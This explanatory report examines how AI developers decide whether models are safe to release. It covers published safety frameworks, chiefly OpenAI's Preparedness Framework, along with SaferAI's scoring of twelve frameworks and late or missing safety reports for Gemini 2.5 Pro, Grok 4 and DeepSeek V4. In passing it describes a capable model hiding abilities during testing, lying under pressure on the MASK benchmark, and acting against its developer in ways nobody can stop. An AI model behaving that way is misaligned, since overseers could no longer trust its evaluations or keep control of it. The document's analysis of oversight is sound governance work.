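# Informal judgement and published safety frameworks in AI developers' risk assessment

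## How AI developers judge whether a model is safe enough

The companies that build the most capable AI models decide for themselves whether a model is too dangerous to train further, use in-house or release, although California and the European Union now require some documentation. The companies consider severe risks, namely that a model might help someone make a biological weapon, automate attacks on computer networks, or act against its developer's instructions in ways nobody can stop.

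Since 2023 many AI developers have published a safety framework, a document that sets out how the developer will identify, measure and limit the risks its models pose. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, argues that developers can deal with problems "in a principled and coherent way" if they choose their thresholds, tests and countermeasures before a model exists. Much of each decision about whether a model is safe enough still rests on informal judgement, meaning estimates or choices that no published rule fixes in advance and whose basis outsiders cannot reproduce.

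### From case-by-case decisions to published frameworks

In February 2019 OpenAI announced a text generator called GPT-2 but held back the full version for fear of misuse. It released progressively larger versions of the model, ending with the full one that November. Before releasing GPT-4 in 2023, the company asked more than fifty outside experts to look for dangerous abilities. It described this work in a system card, a report published with a model that covers its tests, risks and safeguards. OpenAI clearly considered risk both times, but it had not published beforehand which findings would stop or delay a release, so outsiders could not tell whether a model had passed its tests.

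In the second half of 2023, AI developers began to publish rules for judging whether a model is safe enough. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed that developers write such rules down, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) dates the first policy to September 2023. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy around that time. The UK government asked companies for their safety policies the same year. In an update for the UK's AI Safety Summit, OpenAI (2023) described a framework it was still developing. OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) on 18 December.

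The practice became a shared commitment at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, when sixteen companies agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) and undertook to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France. Each company must name the thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless mitigated, explain how it set them, and keep the remaining risk below them. If it can't, it must not develop or deploy the model. The companies also promised public transparency, except for details that would increase risk and sensitive commercial information. A note at the end of the text states that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", but does not specify who should be able to make that assessment.

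Four more companies signed later, and by December 2025 METR had counted twelve published frameworks. Six of the original sixteen signatories do not appear on its list: IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that developers differ in how they define thresholds, how often they test, and how much margin they leave between a test result and a threshold. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores the frameworks low against established risk-management criteria.

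### The steps from an imagined harm to a release

*Emerging Practices in Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Buhl, Bucknall and Masterson, 2025) divides a framework into risk identification and assessment, risk mitigation, and governance. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025, shows well how these parts connect, because it describes both the tests and the people who read them. OpenAI announced a revision in August 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). The second version's two danger levels, High and Critical, were still in use that November, when OpenAI rated a hacking model for vetted customers as Critical, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

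AI developers start with threat modelling, a method they adopted from cybersecurity and defence. Analysts either begin with a catastrophe, such as a biological attack, and ask how a model could make it more likely, or begin with what models can do and ask how someone could abuse it. They consult specialists and run tabletop exercises. Nuclear engineers can often estimate risk from records of failed components, but AI analysts have little history to draw on. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that risk estimates for AI are mostly qualitative and that any numbers often come from expert opinion.

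OpenAI tracks a danger only if it meets five criteria. There must be a plausible causal path to the harm, tests must be able to measure the relevant ability, the harm must be severe, it must have been out of reach with the tools of about 2021, and it must be immediate or beyond repair. "Severe" means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Three categories meet the criteria: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which is a model's ability to speed up AI research.

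People still have to apply the criteria, and they reach different answers. OpenAI removed persuasion from its list in the 2025 version because it did not fit the definition of severe harm. Google DeepMind includes harmful manipulation, according to METR's comparison. OpenAI also covers harmful manipulation in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European rules. OpenAI therefore now works with two definitions of the harm it is trying to prevent, and the newer one sets a far lower threshold for catastrophe, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of losses from a single incident.

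A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability at which the developer has to strengthen its safeguards. OpenAI has two thresholds for each category of risk.

| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives a novice "meaningful" help, compared with the tools of 2021, in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the making of a biological threat without human intervention |
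| Cybersecurity | Automates whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets, or the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant flaws | Develops working exploits for unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or devises and executes new attack strategies from a broad goal |
| AI self-improvement | Has the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research; one sign would be a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

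A model at the High level needs strong security controls and, for biology and cybersecurity, safeguards against misuse before outsiders can use it. At the Critical level, OpenAI's 2025 framework requires the company to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards for that level. OpenAI had not specified them at the time, but wrote that it had no Critical model and expected to update the framework before it had one.

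The table gives a fair idea of what OpenAI worries about, but it's less useful for judging whether a model has reached a threshold. For example, it's unclear how much help to a novice counts as "meaningful". Only the threshold for speeding up AI research includes a number, and even there someone has to decide what counts as a generation of progress.

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. OpenAI runs quick automated tests on every model that its safety framework covers, and decides in advance which scores suggest that a model may be near a threshold. In slower work that it calls "deep dives", experts try to get dangerous help from the model, outside firms test it, or researchers run studies in a biology laboratory. The biological tests cover five stages of making and using a weapon, from the idea to the release of the agent, and include practical questions such as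 how to fix a laboratory process that has gone wrong.

Poor testing can easily make a model look safer than it is, so OpenAI requires testers to use the model's strongest settings, a version that almost never refuses, and the best available scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools and work in steps). OpenAI also treats the results of any single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do, since users may later find better methods.

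OpenAI's framework does not set a figure for any of the warning scores or a minimum amount of testing. A committee of OpenAI staff, the Safety Advisory Group, decides whether a deep dive takes place and, in doubtful cases, whether the framework covers a model at all. Models are independently tested for dangerous abilities only if OpenAI thinks they warrant it, and only "when available and feasible".

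A determination is the developer's formal decision on whether a model has reached a threshold. Staff compile the results into a Capabilities Report, and the advisory group can find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it hasn't, or ask for more research. The determination doesn't rest on any score alone. OpenAI writes that it also "reflects holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence".

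Developers have a decent reason to use judgement rather than a mechanical rule. A model may do badly because the testers handled it badly, and it may do well on a written test without being much use to a real attacker. On the second problem, OpenAI's governance framework says that some evaluations can help to rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but that a pass does not prove it has. A mechanical rule would base decisions on such errors. Without one, however, two careful people can read the same report, disagree, and find nothing in the framework to settle it.

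OpenAI's assessment of Astra, a model it had not yet released, illustrates how developers use judgement to apply a published threshold. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that internal evaluations "in addition to expert assessments" had led it to conclude that it could not rule out a Critical level of hacking ability. After more tests, it announced in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that the model did meet the threshold. The definition of Critical had not changed between the two announcements, but people at OpenAI had more evidence to judge against it.

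**Choosing safeguards.** Once a model crosses a threshold, OpenAI staff list the ways it could cause severe harm and match each to a safeguard. They also choose how to measure whether the safeguard works and what level it has to reach. All of this goes into a Safeguards Report, with an estimate of the remaining risk and any limits of the evidence. For the risk from malicious users, OpenAI accepts arguments that nobody can coax the model into helping, that monitors would catch the user in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. For the risk that a model misbehaves on its own, staff can argue, for instance, that it lacks the autonomy to do serious damage or that overseers would notice and stop it.

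An appendix to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework gives pages of examples, which OpenAI warns are not a checklist. The AI Lab Watch blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* credits the 2025 version with clearer thinking about how tests and safeguards fit together, but objects that OpenAI says almost nothing about how certain it has to be that a safeguard works, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". This reading of the text seems right. OpenAI could answer that methods for testing safeguards are young, and that a fixed standard from 2025 might already look silly. That would explain why the framework doesn't set a required level of certainty, but it wouldn't give outsiders anything to check.

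No safeguard eliminates risk entirely, so developers must decide how much remaining risk to accept. OpenAI requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm but doesn't attach a probability to that phrase. The Frontier Model Forum describes two baselines: a developer can compare the risk with a fixed point in the past, or measure only how much its model adds to the danger that other models already pose. The second baseline is more realistic in a competitive market, but it allows what the Forum calls "risk creep", in which each release makes the next look acceptable.

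OpenAI sets its High threshold for biological capability relative to the tools available in 2021, but its advisory group also considers the risk from competitors' models when it judges safeguards. OpenAI reserves the right to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It may do so only if it rigorously confirms that this has happened, announces the change, stays more protective than the rival, and judges that overall risk does not "meaningfully" rise. These conditions are sensible, and OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

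### Who makes the decision at OpenAI

Three bodies take part in the decision at OpenAI. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company, reviews the reports and recommends what to do. OpenAI's leadership, which the framework defines as the chief executive or their designee, makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk on the company's behalf. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process and can demand information and review decisions, which the board can reverse.

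The committee is the newest of these arrangements in its current form. OpenAI (2025) dates its formation to May 2024. That September, the company said in *An update on our safety & security practices* (OpenAI, 2024) that the committee would become an independent oversight committee of the board, led by the computer scientist Zico Kolter.

Under OpenAI's published framework, the advisory group does most of the analysis but has no final say. Leadership appoints its members and chair for renewable one-year terms and can make decisions without the group. OpenAI states in an appendix that the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". One can defend this arrangement, since somebody has to answer for the decision and an internal panel with a veto would not clearly answer to anyone. But the people who judge the evidence depend for their seats on the people who want to ship the product. The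 board is the only check with real force, and it acts after the decision, on information that comes largely from management.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the latest account of these roles, adds safety reviews before a model moves from research to internal use and from there to the public. The 2025 framework sends the advisory group every deployment in scope, whereas the new document says only that determinations "may be reviewed" with the group. This looser wording may just mean that the new internal checkpoints don't all need the full group, but it could also mean that the group's review of deployments is now optional.

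### Where informal judgement comes in

Judgement is unavoidable at every step above, but it does a different job depending on whether there is a rule nearby.

A developer with no published safety framework relies entirely on informal judgement to decide whether a model is safe enough, as OpenAI did with GPT-2 and GPT-4. Developers that have a framework also rely on judgement for dangers it leaves out. OpenAI, for example, handles persuasion through its usage policies and its rules for model behaviour, so its framework sets no High or Critical level for persuasion.

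Developers use judgement to interpret words that a framework's rules leave open, such as "meaningful" or "sufficiently". They rely on judgement more as models improve. Some evaluations are now saturated, meaning that models score too high for the tests to show that they lack the dangerous ability. The developer then has to treat the threshold for that ability as crossed or find other grounds for concluding that the model has not reached it. Those grounds may be little more than the opinion of people who have worked with the model.

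Judgement can also lead a developer to do more than its framework requires. OpenAI reports that it has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule out that they were, even without direct evidence, although its 2025 Preparedness Framework contains no such rule. Such precautions are welcome, and they can go further than anything a company would have promised in writing. But they are also easy to withdraw, because dropping them breaks no commitment and outsiders may not learn of the change.

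### Four questions to ask of a release decision

Readers can learn fairly little about how well a company made a particular decision from whether it has a safety framework. Four questions are more informative, and OpenAI partly answered each of them in its 2025 framework.

Outsiders can hold a company to a safety threshold only if the company published it before testing the model. OpenAI set out its categories, its two danger levels and the order of the steps in advance, but it did not specify the scores, the required strength of safeguards or the acceptable level of risk.

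The same sentence in a system card can be based on an automated test, a laboratory study or an informal poll of staff, and these deserve very different amounts of trust. It also matters whether the people judging the model had a stake in its launch. Under OpenAI's rules, the advisory group may ask for independent expert opinion but doesn't have to.

For major deployments, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its testing, its evaluations in each category and its reasons for the decision, plus information on safeguards for models beyond High. It may redact or summarise this material to protect safety or intellectual property. Employees can ask for a summary of the results and of the advisory group's recommendation. The decision rests on two documents, the Capabilities Report and the Safeguards Report, which go to the advisory group. OpenAI does not promise to publish either in full.

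The 2025 Preparedness Framework names no outside body that could order a correction, and sets no penalty, if OpenAI misjudges a risk or breaks its commitments. Any employee can report a suspected violation, and OpenAI says it will investigate and take "appropriate and proportional corrective action". The Seoul commitments are voluntary, but California has since passed a law that requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. OpenAI has put forward its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet that requirement. When it published that document, OpenAI (2026) explained that the Preparedness Framework also covers internal practices that go beyond what the law requires.

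## What twelve published frameworks commit their authors to

Most of the safety frameworks from OpenAI's competitors commit them to even less than OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does. Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management, scored twelve frameworks on how much they commit each company to do. Their study, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, was published in 2025 and revised in 2026. Anthropic came first with 34% of the available marks, and OpenAI second with 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%.

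### How the scoring works

The researchers took their 65 criteria from an earlier risk-management framework by Campos and colleagues (2025), which adapts methods from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Three of the study's six authors also worked on that framework, so the study measures companies partly against its authors' own idea of good practice. The researchers scored twelve companies on every criterion and gave a written reason and suggestions for improvement with each of the 780 scores.

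A score of 0% means that the company doesn't mention the subject, and 100% means that the researchers saw no room for improvement. They could also award 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90%. A company that writes "we will" generally scores higher than one that writes "we may consider".

One criterion is whether the company has defined its risk tolerance, the most risk it is willing to accept, for every kind of danger it covers. A description in words is enough. Meta scored 75% because it lists the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent in each area, such as widespread economic damage from automated fraud. xAI, the developer of the Grok models, scored 50% because it sets a limit for misuse (more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage) but none for loss of control, where a model acts in ways people can't stop. Google DeepMind scored 10% because it refers to a "heightened risk of severe harm"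 without defining it.

A stricter criterion is met only if a company states the same tolerance as a combination of severity and probability. For example, a company could write that it accepts less than a 1% chance per year of causing more than $500 million in damage. No company scored above 10% on this criterion. OpenAI scored 10% because it puts numbers on severe harm, but it doesn't say what probability of such harm it would accept.

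The researchers then weighted each criterion by how important they considered it and averaged the results within four dimensions, which count equally towards the total.

| Dimension | What the criteria ask for | Median | Highest score | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Known dangers, a search for unknown ones, and models of how harm could happen | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
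| Risk analysis and evaluation | A risk tolerance, and measurable thresholds that keep risk below it | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
| Risk treatment | Security, safeguards against misuse and loss of control, and checks that they keep working | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Risk governance | Who decides, who can object, and who audits the result | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |

The last column shows the researchers' estimate for a hypothetical framework that matches the best score any company earned on each criterion. It would score 54% overall, three times the median. Companies could therefore improve their frameworks a great deal by copying each other, which counters the objection that scores were low because the researchers were asking for the impossible.

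For 16 of the 65 criteria, the highest score went to a company other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI or Meta. G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates, promises annual external audits of its compliance and has a management committee for AI risk. The South Korean company Naver commits to testing its models every three months, or whenever their performance increases sixfold. G42 came third, and the researchers disclose that SaferAI helped to write its framework.

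It's easier to promise an annual audit when your models are not yet dangerous, so the 54% may overstate what a leading developer would agree to. That figure also combines the highest of the twelve scores on each criterion, and those tend to be the ones where the researchers were too generous. Even so, the gap between 54% and 18% is too large for scoring errors to explain much of it.

The gap is widest in governance. Banks and power companies have long had risk committees and internal auditors, and AI developers could adopt both. Risk analysis is harder because nobody has a proven way to calculate how likely a model is to cause a catastrophe. Even combining every company's best work on risk analysis yields a score of only 39%.

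### Two clauses and what outsiders can check

The discretion is easier to see in individual sentences than in averages. In its August 2025 framework, xAI writes that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks are "material and unjustifiable". xAI could shut down its own system anyway, so the word "may" adds no commitment. The condition is also loose, because xAI does not define a material risk or state what would justify one.

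An outsider therefore can't predict from this clause whether xAI would shut down a dangerous model. They could see whether a public service had gone offline, but that wouldn't show whether xAI had kept its word, because the text allows xAI either to shut the model down or to keep it running.

The clause also shows a weakness in the scoring. Four companies shared the highest mark, 50%, on the criterion for stopping work when safeguards fall short. Stelling and colleagues gave xAI that mark despite calling its commitment heavily hedged. OpenAI also received 50%, for a much stronger promise to halt development at the Critical level. It fairly lost marks for not saying whether it would withdraw a model already in use, but a reader who saw only the scores would think the two companies had promised about the same.

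OpenAI drafted its clause on competitors more carefully. The clause lets it relax its safeguards if another developer builds or releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable protection. Outsiders can check some of the conditions described above.

The most useful of these is the promise to acknowledge the change publicly. If OpenAI lowered its requirements under this clause without announcing it, it would break its framework, and an employee or journalist who found out could say so. But outsiders would struggle to find out on their own, because OpenAI doesn't promise to publish the full report on a model's safeguards. The framework also doesn't specify whether the announcement has to come before the change.

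OpenAI also promises to remain more protective than the other developer and to share information that supports this claim, though it doesn't say with whom. Outsiders could test part of the claim by putting the same dangerous requests to both companies' public models, but they couldn't compare how well each company monitors its users or protects its models from theft.

The condition that overall risk must not "meaningfully" increase gets easier to meet the worse a competitor behaves. If a competitor releases a model that will help anyone make a biological weapon, attackers can use that model, so OpenAI adds less danger by relaxing its own safeguards than it would have before. The promise to stay more protective adds little assurance, since almost any safeguard is better than none. An outsider can predict that OpenAI might lower its requirements, but not by how much.

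On a plain reading of the framework, the Safety Advisory Group could also accept weaker safeguards because of a competitor's model without OpenAI invoking the clause. The group already takes competitors' models into account when it judges safeguards, and the framework doesn't require an announcement when this affects the result. OpenAI could reply that the safeguards must still "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but outsiders couldn't tell whether the group had relaxed that standard.

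Other companies have written similar provisions. Anthropic's policy of May 2025 allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor had already created the danger, reasoning that Anthropic would then add little to it. If it did so, Anthropic promised to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. Meta's threshold applies only if its model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, so a competitor's equally dangerous model could keep Meta's below the threshold.

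There's a reasonable case for such provisions, since a careful company that gives up customers to a careless one may not make anyone safer. The drawback is the "risk creep" described above.

### What the scores leave out

Stelling and colleagues scored what companies had written, which doesn't always match what they do. The researchers give the example of xAI, which released its Grok 4 model without a model card although it had committed to sharing evaluation results. Scores can also be too low, because a developer with excellent internal procedures but a cautious legal department might publish very little.

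The researchers defend their choice by arguing that a framework is supposed to let the public inspect a company's plans, so good procedures that nobody can see shouldn't count. This argument works for measuring what outsiders can rely on, but the scores can't show which company is safest.

Scoring frameworks on whether they include certain procedures doesn't show whether those procedures are any good. A company can set a clear threshold far too high, or hire an auditor who doesn't understand AI, and still get credit for having a threshold and an audit. California can now fine large developers for breaking their own frameworks, which may lead them to follow the frameworks more closely but could also encourage them to promise less.

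The scoring also involved judgement. One researcher scored three of the dimensions and another scored governance, then two more reviewed the results. Because the reviewers checked existing scores, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent scorers would have been. Small differences in the ranking don't mean much. Meta scored one point higher than Google DeepMind, for instance, but AI Lab Watch, which also considers research and other safety work, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

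The age of the documents also matters. Anthropic's 34% is for version 2.2 of its policy. Version 3, released in February 2026, no longer includes the promise to pause unilaterally.

The International AI Safety Report 2026 supports two of the study's main concerns, that quantitative risk thresholds are lacking and that little has been done to assess whether companies comply with their frameworks. The second gap is more serious for anyone using these scores. Without information on compliance, it's hard to know whether a company that scores 34% is twice as trustworthy as one that scores 17%, or no more trustworthy at all.

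The *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades nine companies on their safety frameworks and five other areas, including their governance and the harm their products already cause. According to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, seven researchers and governance experts decided the grades using public data and information from the companies.

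Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Anthropic again came first, with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind, with a C each. xAI, the Chinese developer DeepSeek and the French developer Mistral failed. For safety frameworks alone, the best grade was a B-, and two of the nine companies received an F.

The two gradings agree on who leads, which is mildly reassuring about the method, although both rely heavily on the same public documents. The institute also surveyed the companies, but xAI, DeepSeek, Mistral and Alibaba didn't respond. Mistral objected that the grading didn't suit its practice of publishing models that users can download and modify. This could explain some of its low marks, since a company can't monitor or withdraw a model that runs on other people's computers, but that lack of control doesn't make the model any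 less dangerous.

### Whether imperfect commitments are worth having

Low scores could mean that the frameworks are young, or that they were never capable of doing their job. Collman, Rogero and Brewer argue for the second explanation in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could be catastrophic, published their essay in a series whose authors speak only for themselves. They examined five frameworks, including the first version of OpenAI's, from December 2023.

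The essay argues that a company should estimate the total risk it imposes on society and stop if that risk exceeds the benefits. The frameworks instead list the dangers a company can foresee and explain how it will deal with each. They leave out the chance that staff overlook a danger, that tests miss a dangerous ability, or that a safeguard fails. A capable model might even hide an ability during testing. Companies don't estimate any of these probabilities, yet they proceed as if their total were small. The essay calls this confidence unreasonable.

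Their best example comes from Anthropic's policy of March 2025. Anthropic promised to make a "compelling case" that it wasn't overlooking any threat that posed a substantial risk, but it also left highly persuasive AI out of its commitments because it didn't yet understand that danger well enough. The two positions are hard to reconcile, since Anthropic could hardly show that it was safe to leave out a danger it didn't understand.

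Some of the essay's criticism is out of date. One objection is that companies treat a poor test result as proof that a model lacks an ability, but under its 2025 framework OpenAI treats test results as a lower bound on a model's abilities. The complaint about missing probabilities has held up better, since Stelling and colleagues found that all twelve frameworks omit them.

Collman and colleagues want companies to publish numerical risk estimates even if they have to guess, and they point out that NASA publishes estimates of the chance of catastrophic failure. They say the criticism any number would attract is largely the reason to publish it, because people can dispute and correct a number but can do little with an assurance that the risk is acceptable.

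The authors also believe that superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people, would most likely end in disaster if anyone built it today. A reader who finds that far-fetched can still accept their argument about unmeasured risk, but will probably find it less urgent.

Before the essay appeared, Karnofsky (2024) argued in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* for publishing imperfect commitments, because waiting for something better would take too long. He conceded much of what the essay says, describing the companies' commitments as often vague and short on justification and warning against confusing them with risk management in a mature industry.

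To judge the risk from biological weapons properly, for example, a company would need to know which weapons AI can help with, which attackers it would help, and by how much. Karnofsky doubts that anyone can answer such questions with solid evidence until dangerous models exist, and by then the risk may be considerable. In other industries, good risk management took decades to develop. He therefore proposes that companies release an early version of their commitments, find out what's wrong with it, and improve it, as they do with their products. Critics should spend less time on the lack of rigour and more on how often companies revise their frameworks and whether they resolve the questions they left open.

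The disagreement depends largely on whether companies will get the chance to learn from their mistakes. Releasing early works well for software because a bad version usually causes limited damage and the developer can fix it. It would work for AI safety too if the first failures were small, but a company can't count on improving its framework afterwards if the first serious failure might kill millions of people. Karnofsky's best reply is that delay has the same problem, since companies will keep building models while researchers look for a better method.

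His approach also depends on revisions improving the frameworks, and the record so far is poor. Stelling and colleagues saw two companies revise their frameworks during the study, and both weakened commitments without clearly explaining why. Google DeepMind had said its threshold for AI research would apply if, for example, AI progress became twice as fast as it was from 2020 to 2024. The new version refers only to a substantial acceleration over "historical rates", and replaces the names of three internal councils with an "appropriate governance function". xAI's final version dropped its earlier commitment to have outside experts test its safeguards.

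These changes might reflect lessons learned, since an exact threshold can turn out to be a bad one. A company that removes a threshold from the public text may also still use it internally. But outsiders can't learn from an unexplained revision, which defeats much of the purpose of revising in public. According to Axios, the Future of Life Institute index concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or removed earlier commitments to pause development.

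Karnofsky is probably right that a rough framework is better than none, if only because critics can compare the next version with it. But that doesn't justify leaving out probabilities. A company could publish a rough estimate of the chance that its model causes a catastrophe, explain how it arrived at the number, and correct it in the next version. None of the twelve companies had done this in its framework.

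## Models released with a late or missing safety report

To learn how a company judged a particular model, outsiders need the safety report that comes with the release, because the company's framework doesn't contain that information. Several leading developers have released models without a report. On the day of such a launch, outsiders can't tell whether the company failed to check if the model was dangerous, assessed it and kept the results private, or will publish the results later. Critics sometimes take a missing report to mean that nobody checked.

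If a company did no assessment, it released its model without knowing how dangerous it was. If it did an assessment but didn't publish it, the work may have been excellent, but outsiders have only the company's word for that. If the report is late, outsiders can eventually check the reasoning, but by then people will have been using the model for weeks or months.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, Google's name for a system card, although it advertised the model as its most capable yet. Fortune (2025) reported in April that critics saw this as a breach of promises Google had made to the US government and at the Seoul summit.

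Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, said on 3 April that the release was "experimental". She said Google had already run safety tests and would publish a model card when it launched the finished version. Days earlier, Google had opened the model to all of its free users, hundreds of millions of people, to get it "into more people's hands asap". Experimental status would be a decent reason to delay the report on a small trial, but it does not stop someone in a release this wide from seeking the model's help with a cyberattack.

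Google published a six-page model card later in April. Kevin Bankston, an AI governance adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called it "meager", according to Fortune. Google promised a more detailed technical report once the final version was available.

The card did not initially mention any testing by outsiders, according to a timeline by PauseAI, a group that campaigns against the rapid development of powerful AI. On 28 April Google added a mention of "third party external testers" without naming them. In its technical reports up to June, Google still didn't name the testers or disclose whether any government had taken part.

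On 29 August PauseAI published an open letter in which 60 British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of violating the Seoul commitments, as Fortune (2025) reported. The signatories, including the former defence secretary Des Browne, wrote that the release "sets a dangerous precedent". They also argued that labelling a publicly available model "experimental" did not excuse Google from its obligations. Google had denied the same charge in April, when a spokesperson told Fortune that any suggestion it had reneged on its commitments was "inaccurate".

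Google has a stronger defence on timing than on outside testing. Even PauseAI accuses it of violating only the "spirit" of a commitment by publishing late, presumably because the Seoul text doesn't set a deadline for each model's report. But the signatories also promised to disclose whether outside organisations, such as government safety institutes, were involved in testing. PauseAI notes that Google didn't disclose this even when reporters asked, and a general denial doesn't address that complaint.

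The evidence indicates that Google assessed the model but published the results late. It is less certain that Google finished the assessment before the launch, because outsiders have only Doshi's statement to rely on. The card appeared within weeks, which is consistent with her account, but Google could have done some of the work after the launch.

### Grok 4

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, contrasted this with the warnings of xAI's founder, who has called AI more dangerous than nuclear weapons.

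Futurism's *Ring The Alarm* quotes Boaz Barak, a researcher at xAI's competitor OpenAI, who complained that xAI had published no information about safety tests and that it was "unclear if any safety training was done". He did not claim that xAI had done nothing. He also wrote that Grok gave advice on chemical weapons and suicide methods. If so, its safeguards were weak, but xAI may have tested them, seen the same results and released the model anyway.

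OpenAI had itself released GPT-4.1 without a system card earlier that year, saying it wasn't a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable available. Google had similarly excused Gemini's missing report by calling the model "experimental". Both companies chose these labels themselves, and no outside body decides when they apply.

xAI had committed to sharing evaluation results but didn't publish its first model card until August. It released the final version of its framework at the same time, without the outside testing promised in the draft that existed at launch.

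xAI's final framework sets numerical pass marks, which is rare. Before xAI deploys a model, the model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 "restricted queries" and be dishonest less than half the time on the MASK benchmark. MASK measures how often a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise gives as the truth.

A model that lies in 49% of cases would therefore pass. The AI Lab Watch post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* objects that MASK has "almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment", the danger that a model pursues harmful aims of its own. This seems right, since a model could answer honestly on a benchmark and still do serious damage when it has access to computer systems. xAI wrote that it planned to add thresholds based on other benchmarks.

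The pass mark for misuse is more relevant, but xAI didn't disclose whether it had met it, according to an addition to the LessWrong version of *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*. The same post says that in late August xAI apparently added instructions against misuse to Grok's system prompt, the standing text a model receives before each conversation. If so, people had been using Grok 4 for more than a month without those instructions.

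xAI had clearly assessed Grok 4 by August, so "published late" is a fair description of the report. But the card doesn't settle whether xAI did the assessment before the launch, and the late change to the system prompt suggests that at least some of the safety work came afterwards.

xAI's later record is mixed. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), from April, covers malicious use and loss of control. It also covers the model's abilities in weapons of mass destruction, cybersecurity and manipulation, which xAI assessed under its framework. In July 2026, however, the company released Grok 4.5 without a model card, according to the trade publication Forkast.

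### DeepSeek

The Chinese developer DeepSeek publishes long papers about how it builds its models. On 24 April 2026 it released V4 with open weights, so anyone can download, run and modify the model. The technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), describes tests of general knowledge, mathematics, programming, long documents and office work. The company compared V4 with one of Google's models on more than 3,000 Chinese writing tasks, and asked 85 of its own developers and researchers whether V4 was ready to be their main coding model.

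None of these evaluations measures whether the model would help someone build a weapon or attack a computer network. The discussion of limitations covers the complexity of the model's design and the stability of its training.

DeepSeek (2026) also published a model card for V4, which describes the model's architecture, licence and training data but contains no risk assessment. When Barak criticised xAI in 2025, he named DeepSeek among the companies that customarily publish system or model cards. The V4 card shows that such a document may not contain any safety tests, so it isn't enough to count how many companies publish one.

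The April documents show only that DeepSeek published no assessment. Its staff may have tested V4 for dangerous abilities and left the results out. DeepSeek hadn't signed the Seoul commitments, although it had joined other Chinese companies in making similar promises in China.

DeepSeek became more open later in the year. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) appeared on 26 November and covers a later version of the larger V4 model. DeepSeek commissioned the assessment, but Concordia AI, which researches and advises on AI governance, designed and ran the tests and interpreted the results. DeepSeek didn't review or change the findings, and the fee didn't depend on them.

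These terms are sensible, even though DeepSeek chose and paid its assessor. The report covers only one version and came seven months after the first V4 release. Outsiders still can't tell whether DeepSeek did its own assessment of the model before April.

On 3 December DeepSeek published a risk management policy. According to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*, the policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and sorts unreleased models into three risk tiers. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that the conditions for future releases include restrictions on publishing the weights. These restrictions are probably the most important part of the policy, since DeepSeek can't recall a model once people have downloaded it.

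DeepSeek hasn't yet shown how it will apply the policy to a release. Both the policy and Concordia AI's assessment are about "systemic risk", a term also used in the EU's AI law, so European rules may have influenced both.

### Seoul signatories without a framework

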